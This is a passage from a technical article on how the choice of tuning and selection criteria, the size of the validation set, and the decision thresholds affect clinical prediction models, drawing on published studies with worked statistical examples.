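| Dementia within five years, ages 55 to 84 | 30,000 | 1,029 | 3% | 32 |
| Lung cancer within three years, ages 45 to 65 | 173,373 | 1,065 | 0.6% | 166 |
| Colorectal cancer within a year of a first anemia record | 87,570 | 1,280 | 1.5% | 66 |

They used four algorithms: single decision trees and three methods that combine many trees (AdaBoost, gradient boosting and LightGBM, a fast version of gradient boosting). For each task and algorithm, they ran a grid search with three-fold cross-validation and chose the best hyperparameters by each of the fifteen criteria. This gave 180 models, which they tested on the quarter of patients they had set aside.

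The tuning criterion made the most difference for single trees and AdaBoost. With AdaBoost, the models tuned by AUROC, average precision and recall discriminated best but were the worst calibrated. The models tuned by the other criteria were well calibrated, but their AUROC was at least 10% lower. Good calibration may mean little here, since a model that gives everyone the average risk is also calibrated. A developer could recalibrate a model that discriminates better, but Vereijken and colleagues do not report trying this.

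For gradient boosting, the model tuned by log loss did well on both discrimination and calibration. For LightGBM, tuning by the Brier score gave the best combination of the two, and log loss and AUROC were nearly as good. Single trees tuned by five of the criteria, including log loss and AUROC, all had an AUROC of about 0.76.

Tuning by AUROC often did not produce the model with the highest AUROC on the test patients. Chance could explain this, because each test set contained only 257 to 320 patients with the outcome, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 a standard error of between 0.015 and 0.02. Comparisons between models on the same patients are more precise, but chance could still reverse differences in the third decimal place.

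Tuning by recall often produced the highest recall but usually worsened AUROC, calibration or precision. Vereijken and colleagues advise against using recall, precision or accuracy alone, and suggest maximizing recall subject to a minimum precision, a figure of merit described earlier.

### One patient, with a risk of 1.5% or 51%

Models with similar overall performance often predicted very different risks for the same patient. Among the gradient boosting models for colorectal cancer, one patient's predicted risk ranged from 1.5%, the average for the group, to 51%. These models had the same training data and algorithm, and differed only in the criterion used to tune them.

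This is an example of predictive multiplicity, where several models perform about equally well overall but make different predictions for the same individual. For example, this could happen if two risk factors were equally informative and each of two models used only one of them.

| Risk factors present | Patients | With the condition | Risk from the first model | Risk from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
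| Neither | 250 | 5 | 6% | 6% |
| First only | 250 | 25 | 14% | 6% |
| Second only | 250 | 25 | 6% | 14% |
| Both | 250 | 45 | 14% | 14% |

Both models are calibrated and have the same AUC and log loss, and the same net benefit at every threshold. Yet a clinic that acts when the predicted risk reaches 10% would treat half of its patients differently depending on which model it used. Choosing a more clinical criterion does not help, because the models score the same on any measure that averages over all patients.

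The disagreement is useful information. Of the 500 patients on whom the models disagree, 10% have the condition, so both models' predictions are wrong for this group, and averaging them would correct the error. Vereijken and colleagues cite a published method that uses such disagreements to improve at least one of the models.

The Dutch study does not show how much of the variation came from the tuning criterion. The researchers did not report how much the predictions would change if they kept the same criterion and retrained the models on a resampled set of patients. Flexible models can change a lot under resampling, so some of the spread from 1.5% to 51% might have appeared even with a single criterion. One or two badly calibrated models could also account for the extremes.

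### What the fixed threshold conceals

To see how the disagreements would affect care, Vereijken and colleagues converted the risks into yes-or-no classifications, using each model's average predicted risk as the cutoff. Most models then agreed with the AUROC-tuned model on more than 70% of patients. This agreement is weak, because two models that each flagged a random 20% of patients would agree on 68% of all patients, mostly by leaving the same ones unflagged. The researchers calculate that two models with 70% agreement would classify about 13,000 of the 43,342 patients in the lung cancer test set differently.

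The same cutoff limits what we can conclude from the study about the threshold-based criteria. Vereijken and colleagues intended the share of flagged patients to match the prevalence, but a cutoff at the average risk usually flags many more. In the example above, the prevalence is 10% and each model flags 50% of patients. The cutoff also implies preferences that no clinician stated, such as accepting 166 false positives to avoid missing one lung cancer.

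A clinic might well want a different balance, in which case recall or precision at its own threshold could favor other hyperparameters. The researchers acknowledge that the clinical decision should determine the threshold, and say they fixed it to make the criteria comparable. Their study is therefore good evidence that generic criteria select different models, but it does not test a clinically defined figure of merit.

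### Tuning procedures with the criterion held fixed

Dunias, Van Calster and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models*, kept the criterion the same and varied the procedure around it. Every procedure in their simulation used deviance, which is log loss multiplied by a constant. They mainly studied penalized logistic regression, which fits the coefficients β by maximizing

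log-likelihood − λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The hyperparameter λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients. The lasso penalizes their absolute values instead, which can remove some predictors entirely, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties. The fourth method was a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

The researchers simulated patients with eight predictors, two of which were noise, and set the true relationship so that a perfect model would have an AUC of about 0.75. They varied the share of patients with the outcome (10%, 30% or 50%) and the sample size (from 193 to 1,834). For each of the nine combinations, they generated 500 data sets, tuned the models on each, and tested them on 100,000 new patients.

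They compared five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation, repeated versions of both, and the bootstrap, which draws random samples of patients with replacement. They also tried the one-standard-error rule, a popular variation on cross-validation in which the developer chooses the simplest model whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. The table shows the effect of the rule with five-fold cross-validation on 408 patients, 30% of whom had the outcome.

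| Method | AUC, lowest loss → rule | Calibration slope, lowest loss → rule | Average error in predicted risk, lowest loss → rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.742 → 0.742 | 1.11 → 2.05 | 4.7 → 8.1 points |
| Lasso | 0.741 → 0.734 | 1.05 → 1.66 | 4.7 → 7.7 points |
| Elastic net | 0.741 → 0.742 | 1.11 → 1.94 | 4.8 → 7.9 points |
| Random forest | 0.725 → 0.722 | 1.14 → 1.29 | 7.2 → 7.7 points |

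A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope above 1 means the predicted risks are too close together. With a slope of 2.05 and an average risk of 30%, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% has an actual risk of about 51%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of about 12%. A clinic that treats patients whose risk is above 15% would treat the second patient unnecessarily.

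The ridge model had the same AUC with either rule. A stronger ridge penalty shrinks all the coefficients together, which changes the predicted risks but hardly affects the order of the patients. A developer who tuned a ridge model by AUC would therefore have almost no basis for choosing λ and could end up with badly calibrated risks. Log loss is the better criterion here for any clinic that acts on the predicted risk.

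Plain five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation gave the best calibration overall, and repeating them had no clear benefit. The bootstrap was slightly worse. Repetition did reduce the miscalibration caused by the one-standard-error rule, lowering the calibration slope for ridge regression from 2.05 to 1.41, probably because the standard error is smaller when calculated from 100 splits of the data instead of 5, so the rule allows less simplification. All these differences were smaller in larger samples.

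Dunias and colleagues also developed models on a random sample of 338 women with ovarian tumors, using three predictors, and tested them on the remaining 5,576. For ridge regression, the rule raised the slope from 1.26 to 2.33 and left the AUC at 0.78. The random forest was an exception, with risks that were too extreme under ordinary five-fold cross-validation (slope 0.77). The rule overcorrected the slope to 1.32 but raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.777. This result comes from a single sample, so it is weak evidence against the simulation.

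The researchers suggest that the rule may need data with many predictors to work well. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. On a data set with many predictors, the rule sharply worsened the lasso's AUC, because in two of the ten folds the penalty was so strong that it removed every predictor.

Tuning with a crude criterion may do little harm to how well a simple model ranks patients. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) compares ways of tuning ridge regression in small simulated data sets. With two predictors and 100 patients, the average AUC was 0.735 when tuning by deviance and 0.733 when tuning by classification error. The true model reached only 0.737, so there was almost no room for improvement.

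### Selecting for calibration in cardiac MRI

*Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration* (Dawood, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison in medical imaging, tested whether developers should select models by a measure of calibration. The researchers trained networks to diagnose coronary artery disease from heart scans of 16,022 people, 1,638 of whom had the disease. They used an ordinary network and six versions with training methods meant to discourage confident errors. For each version, they selected a final model once by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and once by expected calibration error. They calculated this error by sorting predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

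For two of the seven versions, both criteria selected the same model. For most of the others, the model selected by balanced accuracy had lower calibration error on the test data, and the model selected by calibration error was more accurate. Dawood and colleagues call this surprising and note that some of the differences were small.

Two features of the study made such a result more likely. The validation set had 1,282 people, perhaps 130 of them with the disease, so both criteria were noisy. All the candidates were also very badly calibrated. The ordinary network had a test calibration error of 0.52, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 52 percentage points. Recalibrating one of the models would have been better than choosing between them. The researchers recommend considering several measures together, including a calibration measure suited to the application.

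### Selecting for timing in ALS

The ALS study introduced earlier, which predicted when patients would need a feeding tube, had a stronger reason for building its own criterion. The clinical question was how many months would pass before a patient needed the tube, but concordance, the usual criterion in such studies, measures only whether the model ranks patients correctly. Doubling every predicted time would make the model useless for planning but leave its concordance unchanged.

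Weinreich and colleagues searched more than 5,000 configurations, including several kinds of neural network and a set of spline models, a more traditional type of survival model, and trained them on data from 3,000 European patients. Tuning by concordance alone made the timing error worse and did not significantly improve concordance or AUC.

The best network and the best spline model ranked patients about equally well, so a developer using concordance could have picked either. But the network's median timing error was significantly smaller, at 3.7 months. The median error was 2.2 months in 299 American patients and 3.4 months in 215 Swedish patients, none of whom the researchers had used for tuning.

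The researchers also found that timing error alone was a poor criterion, since the models that minimized it tended to have a systematic bias that could reduce sensitivity. They therefore added AUC to the score. A median also doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are. If half of the predictions are within four months, the other half could be wrong by five months or by twenty without changing the median.

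### Selecting for the worst-served group

A clinic may require a model to work acceptably for every group of patients, not just on average. The developer can then compute the figure of merit for each group and select the candidate with the best result in the group where it does worst. In this invented example, 800 of 1,000 affected patients belong to a larger group and 200 to a smaller one, and all four models have the same specificity in both groups.

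| Model | Sensitivity, larger group | Sensitivity, smaller group | Affected patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 90% | 70% | 860 |
| M | 86% | 78% | 844 |
| N | 80% | 79% | 798 |
| P | 79% | 79% | 790 |

Selecting by overall sensitivity gives model L. Selecting for the smallest gap between groups gives model P, which is worse than model N for the larger group and no better for the smaller one. Philosophers call narrowing a gap in this way leveling down. To avoid it, the developer can first discard any model if another does better in one group and at least as well in the others. The remaining models form the Pareto front, and model N has the best worst-group result among them.

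Model N also has a drawback, because it finds 2 more patients than model M in the smaller group but 48 fewer in the larger one. A compromise is to select the model whose results are closest to the best that any candidate achieves in each group. Here those best results are 90% and 79%, and the closest model is model M.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared these three selection rules on ten medical image data sets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They grouped patients by age, sex, race or skin type, measured performance by AUC, and ranked the rules from first to third on each data set. For the AUC of the worst-served group, the Pareto rule had an average rank of about 1.5, against about 2.5 for selection by overall performance, a statistically significant difference. Its overall AUC was not significantly worse. None of ten training methods designed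 to reduce bias or cope with new populations significantly outperformed ordinary training, so simply changing the selection rule helped more than the specialized algorithms.

Ranks do not show how much patients gained, since an improvement of 0.001 in AUC counts as much as one of 0.1. Some collections were also very small, with as few as 110 scans.

Much larger effects have appeared in general machine learning. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of how models perform across subgroups, cites earlier work in which selecting models by average accuracy, without information about groups, lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20%. The benchmark mainly selects models by worst-group accuracy, or by worst-class accuracy if the validation data do not identify the groups. With two classes, worst-class accuracy is the lower of sensitivity and specificity at the chosen cutoff.

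Results on health records were much less encouraging. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) predicted deaths in the hospital, long stays and readmissions from three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. It grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. Selecting hyperparameters by the worst group's loss or AUC rarely improved that group's results compared with selecting by average loss.

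For predictions of death in the largest database, selecting by worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007, from 0.827. It also increased the overall calibration error, and the AUC of the worst-served group did not clearly improve. The overall gain was nearly identical whether the researchers grouped patients by age, sex or race, which suggests that it came from selecting by AUC instead of loss and had little to do with the groups. The worst-group models were also chosen from more candidates, because their search covered more settings, including different stopping rules and balanced sampling of the groups.

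Pfohl and colleagues' data show two difficulties with defining the worst-served group. One is that log loss depends on how common the outcome is. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that predicted the average death rate of each patient's age group would have a log loss of 0.171 in the older group and 0.037 in the younger one. The older group would look worst served even if the model was equally good for both, so selecting by worst-group loss would mostly mean tuning the model for the oldest patients. Pfohl and colleagues tested an adjustment for this, but only as part of a different training method.

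AUC avoids that problem but needs enough patients with the outcome in every group. Only about 170 patients under 30 died, and the validation set, which was an eighth of the data, included roughly 21 of them. The test AUC for this age group was 0.73 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.80), so the researchers could not tell with confidence whether it was the worst-served group.

### How far the candidates differed

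These studies probably disagree partly because their candidate models differed. A selection criterion can improve results for a group only if the search has produced a model that serves that group better. Image networks can learn shortcuts that work for most patients but fail for a minority. Their reliance on these shortcuts may vary with the hyperparameters, in which case worst-group selection could choose a network that relies on them less. Pfohl and colleagues searched learning rates, layer sizes and similar settings for networks trained on large sets of records. If all of those networks had already learned most of what could be learned from the records about each group, no selection rule could have helped. The researchers conclude that improving results for a group may require data from more of its patients or more informative data about them.

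Running more hyperparameter searches does not always produce models that perform differently. Meaney, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of methods for tuning machine learning model hyper-parameters*, predicted which of 2.3 million older residents of Ontario would have very high health care costs. They ran nine search methods, each of which tried 100 settings of XGBoost and kept the one with the highest validation AUC. The nine selected models had between 196 and 918 trees, with maximum depths from 7 to 24, but on the test data they all had an AUC of 0.841 or 0.842, a sensitivity of about 41% and nearly perfect calibration. Using a clinical criterion to choose among these nine could therefore hardly have led to a better choice. Meaney and colleagues attribute the similarity to the large sample, the modest number of inputs and the strong relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

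Tuning was still worthwhile, because XGBoost's default settings, with only ten trees, gave an AUC of 0.823 and a sensitivity of 35%. The benefit came from avoiding a poor model, and most reasonable criteria for choosing hyperparameters would probably have done that.

Candidates can also perform similarly on one measure but differently on another. The ridge models in the simulation had equal AUCs but very different calibration, and the ALS models had similar concordance but different timing errors. In both cases, the choice of criterion mattered because the criterion reflected the property that varied. The *Loa loa* experiment had a similar advantage because its search included the number of positive videos needed to call a patient positive. That number affects patients' results but not the scores of single frames.

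A developer can therefore estimate the possible benefit before changing the selection criterion by computing the clinical metric for every model already trained. If sensitivity at 90% specificity ranges from 68% to 71% across the search, and the model chosen by validation loss reaches 70%, a perfect criterion could add only one percentage point. A wider search, with other algorithms, inputs or rules for combining scores, would then help more than a new way of choosing among the same models.

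## When a clinical metric is too noisy to select by

Even when candidate models differ enough for the choice to matter, the validation set may contain too few patients to show which one is best. Sensitivity at a fixed specificity measures what matters clinically, but it depends on the few patients whose scores lie near the cutoff, whereas every patient's score contributes to validation loss. With little data, selecting by validation loss can therefore produce a better model, even though the loss may not measure what matters clinically.

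### Sampling error with 50 ill patients

If a model's true sensitivity is p, the sensitivity observed in n ill patients has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true sensitivity is 90% and the validation set has 50 ill patients, its observed sensitivity has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. If a second model has a true sensitivity of 85% and the two models' errors are independent, the difference between their observed sensitivities has a standard error of 6.6 points, which is larger than the true difference of 5 points. The worse model then has the higher observed sensitivity about 22% of the time, counting ties as half. With 500 ill patients, this happens less than 1% of the time.

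In practice a developer tests both models on the same patients, and the models usually miss some of the same difficult cases. Only the patients on whom they disagree affect the comparison. If the better model alone finds a share b of the ill patients and the worse model alone finds a share c, the standard error of the difference is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

The table applies this to the same two models and 50 ill patients. The first row is the case of independent errors.

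| Found only by the better model | Found only by the worse model | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking them wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 6.6 points | 22% |
| 7% | 2% | 4.2 points | 12% |
| 5% | 0% | 3.1 points | 4% |

In the last row, the worse model can never come out ahead, but the two tie 8% of the time.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) uses a similar idea, which it calls model congruence, to estimate how often published rankings could be due to chance. It estimates that in more than 86% of the classification papers at MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference, the claim that the top method beat the runner-up had more than a 5% probability of being false. A developer who ranks checkpoints on a validation set of similar size faces the same uncertainty.

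The developer also has to estimate the cutoff from the unaffected patients, which adds some error. With 100 of them, an observed specificity of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. If the ROC curve rises by one point of sensitivity per point of false positives at the cutoff, the standard error of the sensitivity grows from 4.2 to 5.2 points.

### The best of 40 checkpoints

The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be inflated. Suppose 40 checkpoints all have a true sensitivity of 90% and their errors are independent. If they are tested on 50 ill patients, the highest observed sensitivity will average about 98%. With 500 patients, it will average about 93%. Real checkpoints from one run make many of the same errors, which reduces the inflation. If the correlation between their observed sensitivities is 0.75, the inflation is roughly halved.

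In this example the inflated score does no harm to patients, because all the checkpoints are equally good. When they differ, noise can lead the developer to a worse one. The expected result depends on the correlation r between the selection criterion, as computed on the validation set, and the true sensitivity. If both follow bell-shaped distributions, the best of 40 candidates by that criterion will on average beat the typical candidate's true sensitivity by

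2.16 × r × τ

where τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true sensitivities. The factor 2.16 is the expected maximum of 40 draws from a standard bell curve. For the observed sensitivity itself, r = τ/√(τ² + σ²), where σ is its standard error.

The next table assumes that true sensitivities average 90% with a τ of 2 points, and that validation loss has a correlation of 0.6 with true sensitivity.

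| Selection criterion | Gain with 50 ill patients | Gain with 500 ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity (unknowable) | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Observed sensitivity | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Validation loss | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |

Here the loss is the better criterion until the validation set has about 130 ill patients, but that number depends heavily on the assumptions. If the candidates share three quarters of their error variance, the shared part cancels in the comparison and the break-even point falls to about 30. It would also fall if the loss were less closely related to sensitivity.

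### Why a loss is usually less noisy

Counting patients above a cutoff ignores how far above or below it they score. If the ill patients' scores follow a bell curve with a known spread, a developer could estimate the sensitivity from their average score. With 50 patients, the standard error would be 2.5 points, compared with 4.2 from counting. Counting would need almost three times as many patients to be as precise.

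Log loss also uses each score's distance from the right answer, but it is not always stable. For the overconfident model described earlier, whose logits were tripled, the ten wrong predictions account for more than 99% of the loss, so the loss depends on a few patients, as sensitivity does. Recalibrating the candidates before comparing their losses reduces this problem.

A loss computed on frames or image patches has many more terms than a metric computed on patients, but not all of those terms add independent information. If the losses on a patient's seven frames have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the seven frames together provide less information than two independent frames would.

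### An experiment with 2,000 models

In *Classifier Loss Under Metric Uncertainty*, Skalak, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2007) tested how the size of the validation set affects the choice of criterion. They trained about 2,000 models on each of 11 two-class problems, two of them medical. The models were of ten types, including neural networks, support vector machines and several kinds of tree ensemble. They trained each model on 4,000 cases and recalibrated it by Platt scaling on another 1,000.

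They then selected the best model by each of nine criteria on sets of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 cases. On separate test data, they measured how far each selected model fell short of the best available model by each of the nine criteria. They repeated this five times with different splits of the data.

With 100 or 200 cases, cross-entropy was the best selection criterion for all nine target metrics. For example, selecting by cross-entropy gave higher accuracy than selecting by accuracy itself. With 500 cases, AUC did as well as cross-entropy on average. Even with 1,000 cases, always selecting by the target metric had no advantage on average over the best general criteria.

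The results for particular metrics varied:

- *F-score.* Cross-entropy was much better on small sets, but with more data the F-score became its own best criterion. The other criteria often favored different models from the F-score even when the researchers selected on the test data itself, so more data could not make them good substitutes.
- *Accuracy.* AUC was a better criterion than accuracy at every size from 100 to 1,000 cases.
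- *Lift.* This compares the rate of positive cases in the top-scoring quarter with the rate overall. Cross-entropy, squared error and AUC all selected models with better lift than lift itself did.

Of these metrics, lift is the closest to a clinical requirement. When the numbers of cases and positives are fixed, it ranks models in the same order as the detection rate among the top 25%, which would suit a clinic that can examine a quarter of its patients. The F-score result is the experiment's main evidence for using a specialized metric once there is enough data.

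The result depended on calibration. When Skalak and colleagues repeated the experiment without recalibrating the models, cross-entropy became a worse criterion for average precision. Selecting by it excluded some models that ranked cases very well but gave poor probabilities. The separate calibration set might have given cross-entropy an unfair advantage, so the researchers also tried models that needed no recalibration and got similar results.

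They suggest that cross-entropy does better on small sets because it is based on maximum likelihood and because it penalizes large errors heavily, but they tested neither explanation. Their sample sizes also include patients without the disease. At a prevalence of 10%, a set of 200 has only 20 ill patients, so a clinical metric may need a much larger set than the 500 or 1,000 cases that were enough in their study.

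### Newer results on the same question

*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) compared tuning by average loss with tuning by the loss of the worst-served group, using simulated data where the two goals conflicted. With 26,000 training points, tuning by either loss gave the lower value of that loss. With 260, tuning by worst-group loss became unreliable, and for one randomized algorithm it produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning by average loss did. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning by the target metric when validation data are plentiful, and say the average loss is often more reliable when they are not.

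In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) examined how often noise leads a search to select a worse setting. They define overtuning as selecting a setting that does worse on new data than one the search had previously ranked first. Overtuning differs from an inflated validation score, which doesn't affect the choice of setting if the ranking is right. They reanalyzed several large collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs where tuning had barely improved on the first setting. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, but in about 10% the selected setting was worse than the first one tried.

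The researchers looked more closely at 14,400 runs on data sets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. Overtuning was somewhat more common with log loss than with accuracy, but when it occurred, it was less than half as large relative to the gain from tuning. With AUC, the odds of overtuning were about twice those with accuracy, and the overtuning was slightly smaller. The common summary that log loss is more robust therefore holds only for the size of overtuning. Each run used the same metric for selection and testing, so these results do not show whether a developer who wants a high AUC should select by log loss.

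Two studies described earlier gave mixed results. Vereijken and colleagues found that tuning by AUROC often failed to give the highest AUROC, as would be expected if the metric were noisy. But Apicella and colleagues got better results from the target metric than from cross-entropy when they ranked all the checkpoints after training. This does not contradict Skalak and colleagues, because Apicella and colleagues did not recalibrate their networks.

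### Overfitting the selection criterion

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, explain the tradeoff in terms of bias and variance. If G is a model's true performance and g is the estimate from a finite sample, then

E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + Var(g)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. An unbiased criterion is correct on average over many validation sets, but the developer has only one. A biased criterion with low variance can lead to a better choice, as long as its best value falls near the truly best model. A bias that is the same for every candidate does not affect the choice, because it leaves their order unchanged.

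The researchers demonstrated the effect with kernel ridge regression, a method that classifies a case by its similarity to the training cases. On 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases each, they tuned the hyperparameters step by step to minimize the cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but after about 30 to 40 steps the average error on new cases began to rise because the search had started to fit chance patterns in the sample. In another experiment, the selected hyperparameters clustered much more tightly around the best values with 256 validation cases than with 64.

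More hyperparameters make the problem worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a version of the method that has one similarity setting for all inputs with a version that has a separate setting for each input. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart disease data set with 13 inputs and 170 training cases, however, the flexible version had a higher test error (22.8% compared with 16.7%), even though it had a better value on the selection criterion (37.0 compared with 42.6, where lower is better). The simple version was significantly better on most of the 13 data sets, and the flexible version on only one.

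Selecting by a smooth loss reduces the risk of overfitting the validation data but does not remove it. The heart disease experiment showed overfitting even though its criterion was a squared error that used every case's score. Cawley and Talbot suggest tuning fewer hyperparameters, stopping the search early, penalizing extreme settings or averaging over several models.

### Repeated and nested cross-validation

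Repeating cross-validation with different random splits makes the criterion depend less on any one split. Schneider and colleagues found that the odds of overtuning were about 25% lower with five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation set, and about 38% lower when the cross-validation was repeated five times. Dunias and colleagues found no clear benefit from repetition in the simulation described earlier, but they tuned mostly simple models by log loss, which probably left less noise to remove.

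Repeating validation does not add patients. If the data contain 50 ill patients, every repeat tests the candidate models on the same 50. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) gives an example in which the outcomes are pure noise around zero. One model always predicts zero, which is correct, and the other predicts the average of the training data. With an 80/20 split, validation selects the second model about 42% of the time, however large the data set is. Using more folds does not eliminate the error. Selecting the wrong model does little harm in this example, because the two models become nearly identical as the data set grows.

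Nested cross-validation has a different purpose, which is to measure performance without the inflation caused by selection:

1. Divide the patients into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Use the other four for the whole selection process, including an inner cross-validation and the choice of cutoff.
3. Test the selected model on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the results.

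The average estimates the performance of the selection process, not of any single model. The developer then runs the same process on all the data to get the final model. Cawley and Talbot compared this approach with the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating with the chosen settings. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets, including 26.3% instead of 27.5% on a breast cancer data set and 3.7% instead of 4.3% on a thyroid data set. These differences were often as large as those between competing algorithms, even though the researchers tuned only two hyperparameters.

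A developer can also use nested cross-validation to compare selection criteria. The inner loop selects models by validation loss in one run and by the clinical metric in another, and the outer folds score both runs by the clinical metric. This shows which criterion works better on that data set, though the result will still be uncertain if few patients are ill.

### Pooling folds after aligning their scores

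With 50 ill patients in five folds, each fold has only ten, so its sensitivity moves in steps of ten points. Pooling the folds reduces the steps to two points, but it requires the rescaling mentioned earlier, which puts the scores from all the folds on a common scale. Delahunt and colleagues use the unaffected patients as the reference. For a score s above their median in fold k, the aligned score is

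s′ = m + σ × (s − mₖ)/σₖ

where mₖ is the median score of the fold's unaffected patients and σₖ is their spread above the median. The target values m and σ are the same for all folds. Scores below the median get the same treatment with the spread below it, since the distributions are often lopsided. The ill patients' scores go through the same conversion.

Suppose the unaffected patients have a median score of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1 in one fold, and a median of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2 in another. A score of 0.4 in the first fold and 0.8 in the second are both two spreads above the median. If both folds are rescaled to a median of 0.3 and a spread of 0.2, both scores become 0.7 and fall on the same side of any single cutoff.

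Delahunt and colleagues note that the method has little effect when a network has already pushed most scores close to 0 or 1. Even after the medians and spreads are matched, the same cutoff may not give 90% specificity in every fold, because that depends on the highest-scoring tenth of the unaffected patients. The developer should therefore check each fold's specificity after alignment. Pooling also hides real differences between the models' score scales, so the final model needs its own cutoff.

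### Smoother metrics and smoother curves

Sliver AUC takes many more values than sensitivity at one cutoff, but it may be only modestly more reliable. Suppose the scores of ill and unaffected patients follow bell curves centered two standard deviations apart. With 50 ill and 450 unaffected patients, sensitivity at 90% specificity and 90% sliver AUC both have a standard error of about 0.065. If a better model increases the separation to 2.2 standard deviations, sensitivity rises by 0.057 and sliver AUC by 0.070. Sliver AUC is therefore more likely to show the improvement, but either metric could easily fail to show it. When the ROC curves cross, as those of models J and K did, sliver AUC can also rank the wrong model higher for a clinic with a fixed operating point.

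Developers can also average the metric over neighboring epochs and choose the middle of the best stretch. This removes isolated spikes, but neighboring checkpoints make similar errors on the same patients. Averaging five epochs would cut the standard error from 4.2 to 1.9 points if their errors were independent, but only to 3.9 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Averaging each epoch's result across cross-validation folds helps more, because every fold contributes different patients. The developer can then choose one epoch number for all the folds if training progresses at a similar pace in each.

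### Using the loss to choose between near-equals

A developer can use the clinical metric to rule out poor candidates and the loss to choose among the rest. *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models to select a top K subset* (2025) describes such a rule for models that choose sites for an intervention. The researchers had many hyperparameter settings and little validation data, and found that selecting by their decision metric led to overfitting. They instead chose the model with the highest likelihood among those that scored at least as well on the decision metric as a model trained only for likelihood. If none did, they chose the model with the best decision score.

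A clinic could set the minimum sensitivity at the best observed sensitivity minus a margin for chance. When two models have similar sensitivities, the difference in the number of ill patients they detect has a standard error of roughly the square root of the number of ill patients on whom they disagree. In this invented example, all three checkpoints have 90% specificity.

| Epoch | Ill patients found, of 50 | Disagreements with epoch 31 | Validation loss |
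|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38 | 10 | 0.250 |
| 22 | 44 | 4 | 0.262 |
| 31 | 46 | 0 | 0.281 |

Epoch 22 finds two fewer patients than epoch 31, which is within one standard error (√4 = 2). Epoch 12 finds eight fewer, which is well over one standard error (√10 ≈ 3). The developer would discard epoch 12 and choose epoch 22 over epoch 31 for its lower loss. If the networks are overconfident, the loss after temperature scaling is a better tie-breaker. Unlike the one-standard-error rule discussed earlier, this procedure does not favor the simplest model, so it does not lead the developer to choose excessive penalties.

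Lei gives a more formal way to find candidates that perform about equally well. The method compares the candidates' losses case by case on the same validation data and tests whether each candidate could be the best. It keeps every candidate that the test cannot rule out, so the set contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The developer can then choose from the set using other criteria. A large set indicates that the validation data cannot clearly identify the best candidate.

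### An untouched test set

None of these methods makes the selected model's validation score a fair estimate of its performance. A fair estimate requires nested cross-validation or a test set that the developer has not used for any earlier decision, including the choice of cutoff. If the developer tests several models on that set and keeps the best, the set becomes another validation set.

Test results also have sampling error. If the final model finds 45 of 50 ill patients, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%, which may be too wide to show that it meets a clinic's minimum of 85%. Reserving more patients for testing would narrow the interval but leave fewer for training and selection. When ill patients are scarce, nested cross-validation makes better use of them during development, and a later study of new patients can provide the independent test.

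## Changing the training loss, the calibration or the threshold instead

Selecting by a clinical metric can only find the best of the models already trained. A developer can also change the training loss before selection, or recalibrate the predicted risks or move the decision threshold afterwards. These changes suit different problems and take very different amounts of work.

| Problem | Repair | What it takes |
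|---|---|---|
| The cutoff does not match the clinic's view of the harms | Move the threshold | A stated preference |
| The ranking is good, but the risks are too high, too low or too extreme | Recalibrate | Some held-out patients |
| The candidate with the lowest loss is not the one that ranks patients best near the cutoff | Select by the clinical metric | Enough ill patients in the validation set |
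| No candidate ranks patients well near the cutoff | Use a more flexible model, better inputs or another training loss | Retraining |
| The model scores objects well but patients badly | Change the rule that combines the scores, or train on patients | Patient labels, and possibly retraining |

### Moving the threshold

If a model's predicted risks are accurate, the best threshold is the break-even risk H/(H + B) derived earlier, where B is the benefit of treating an ill patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) calculates B and H from four utilities, one for each combination of illness and treatment.

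Suppose treatment raises an ill patient's utility from 0.35 to 0.80 and lowers a healthy patient's from 1 to 0.95. Then the benefit B is 0.45, the harm H is 0.05 and the threshold is 10%. If the treatment were twice as harmful to healthy patients, the threshold would rise to 18%, and the clinic would change its cutoff without retraining the model. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* (2025) uses net benefit in a similar way to set the cutoff for AI that reads mammograms.

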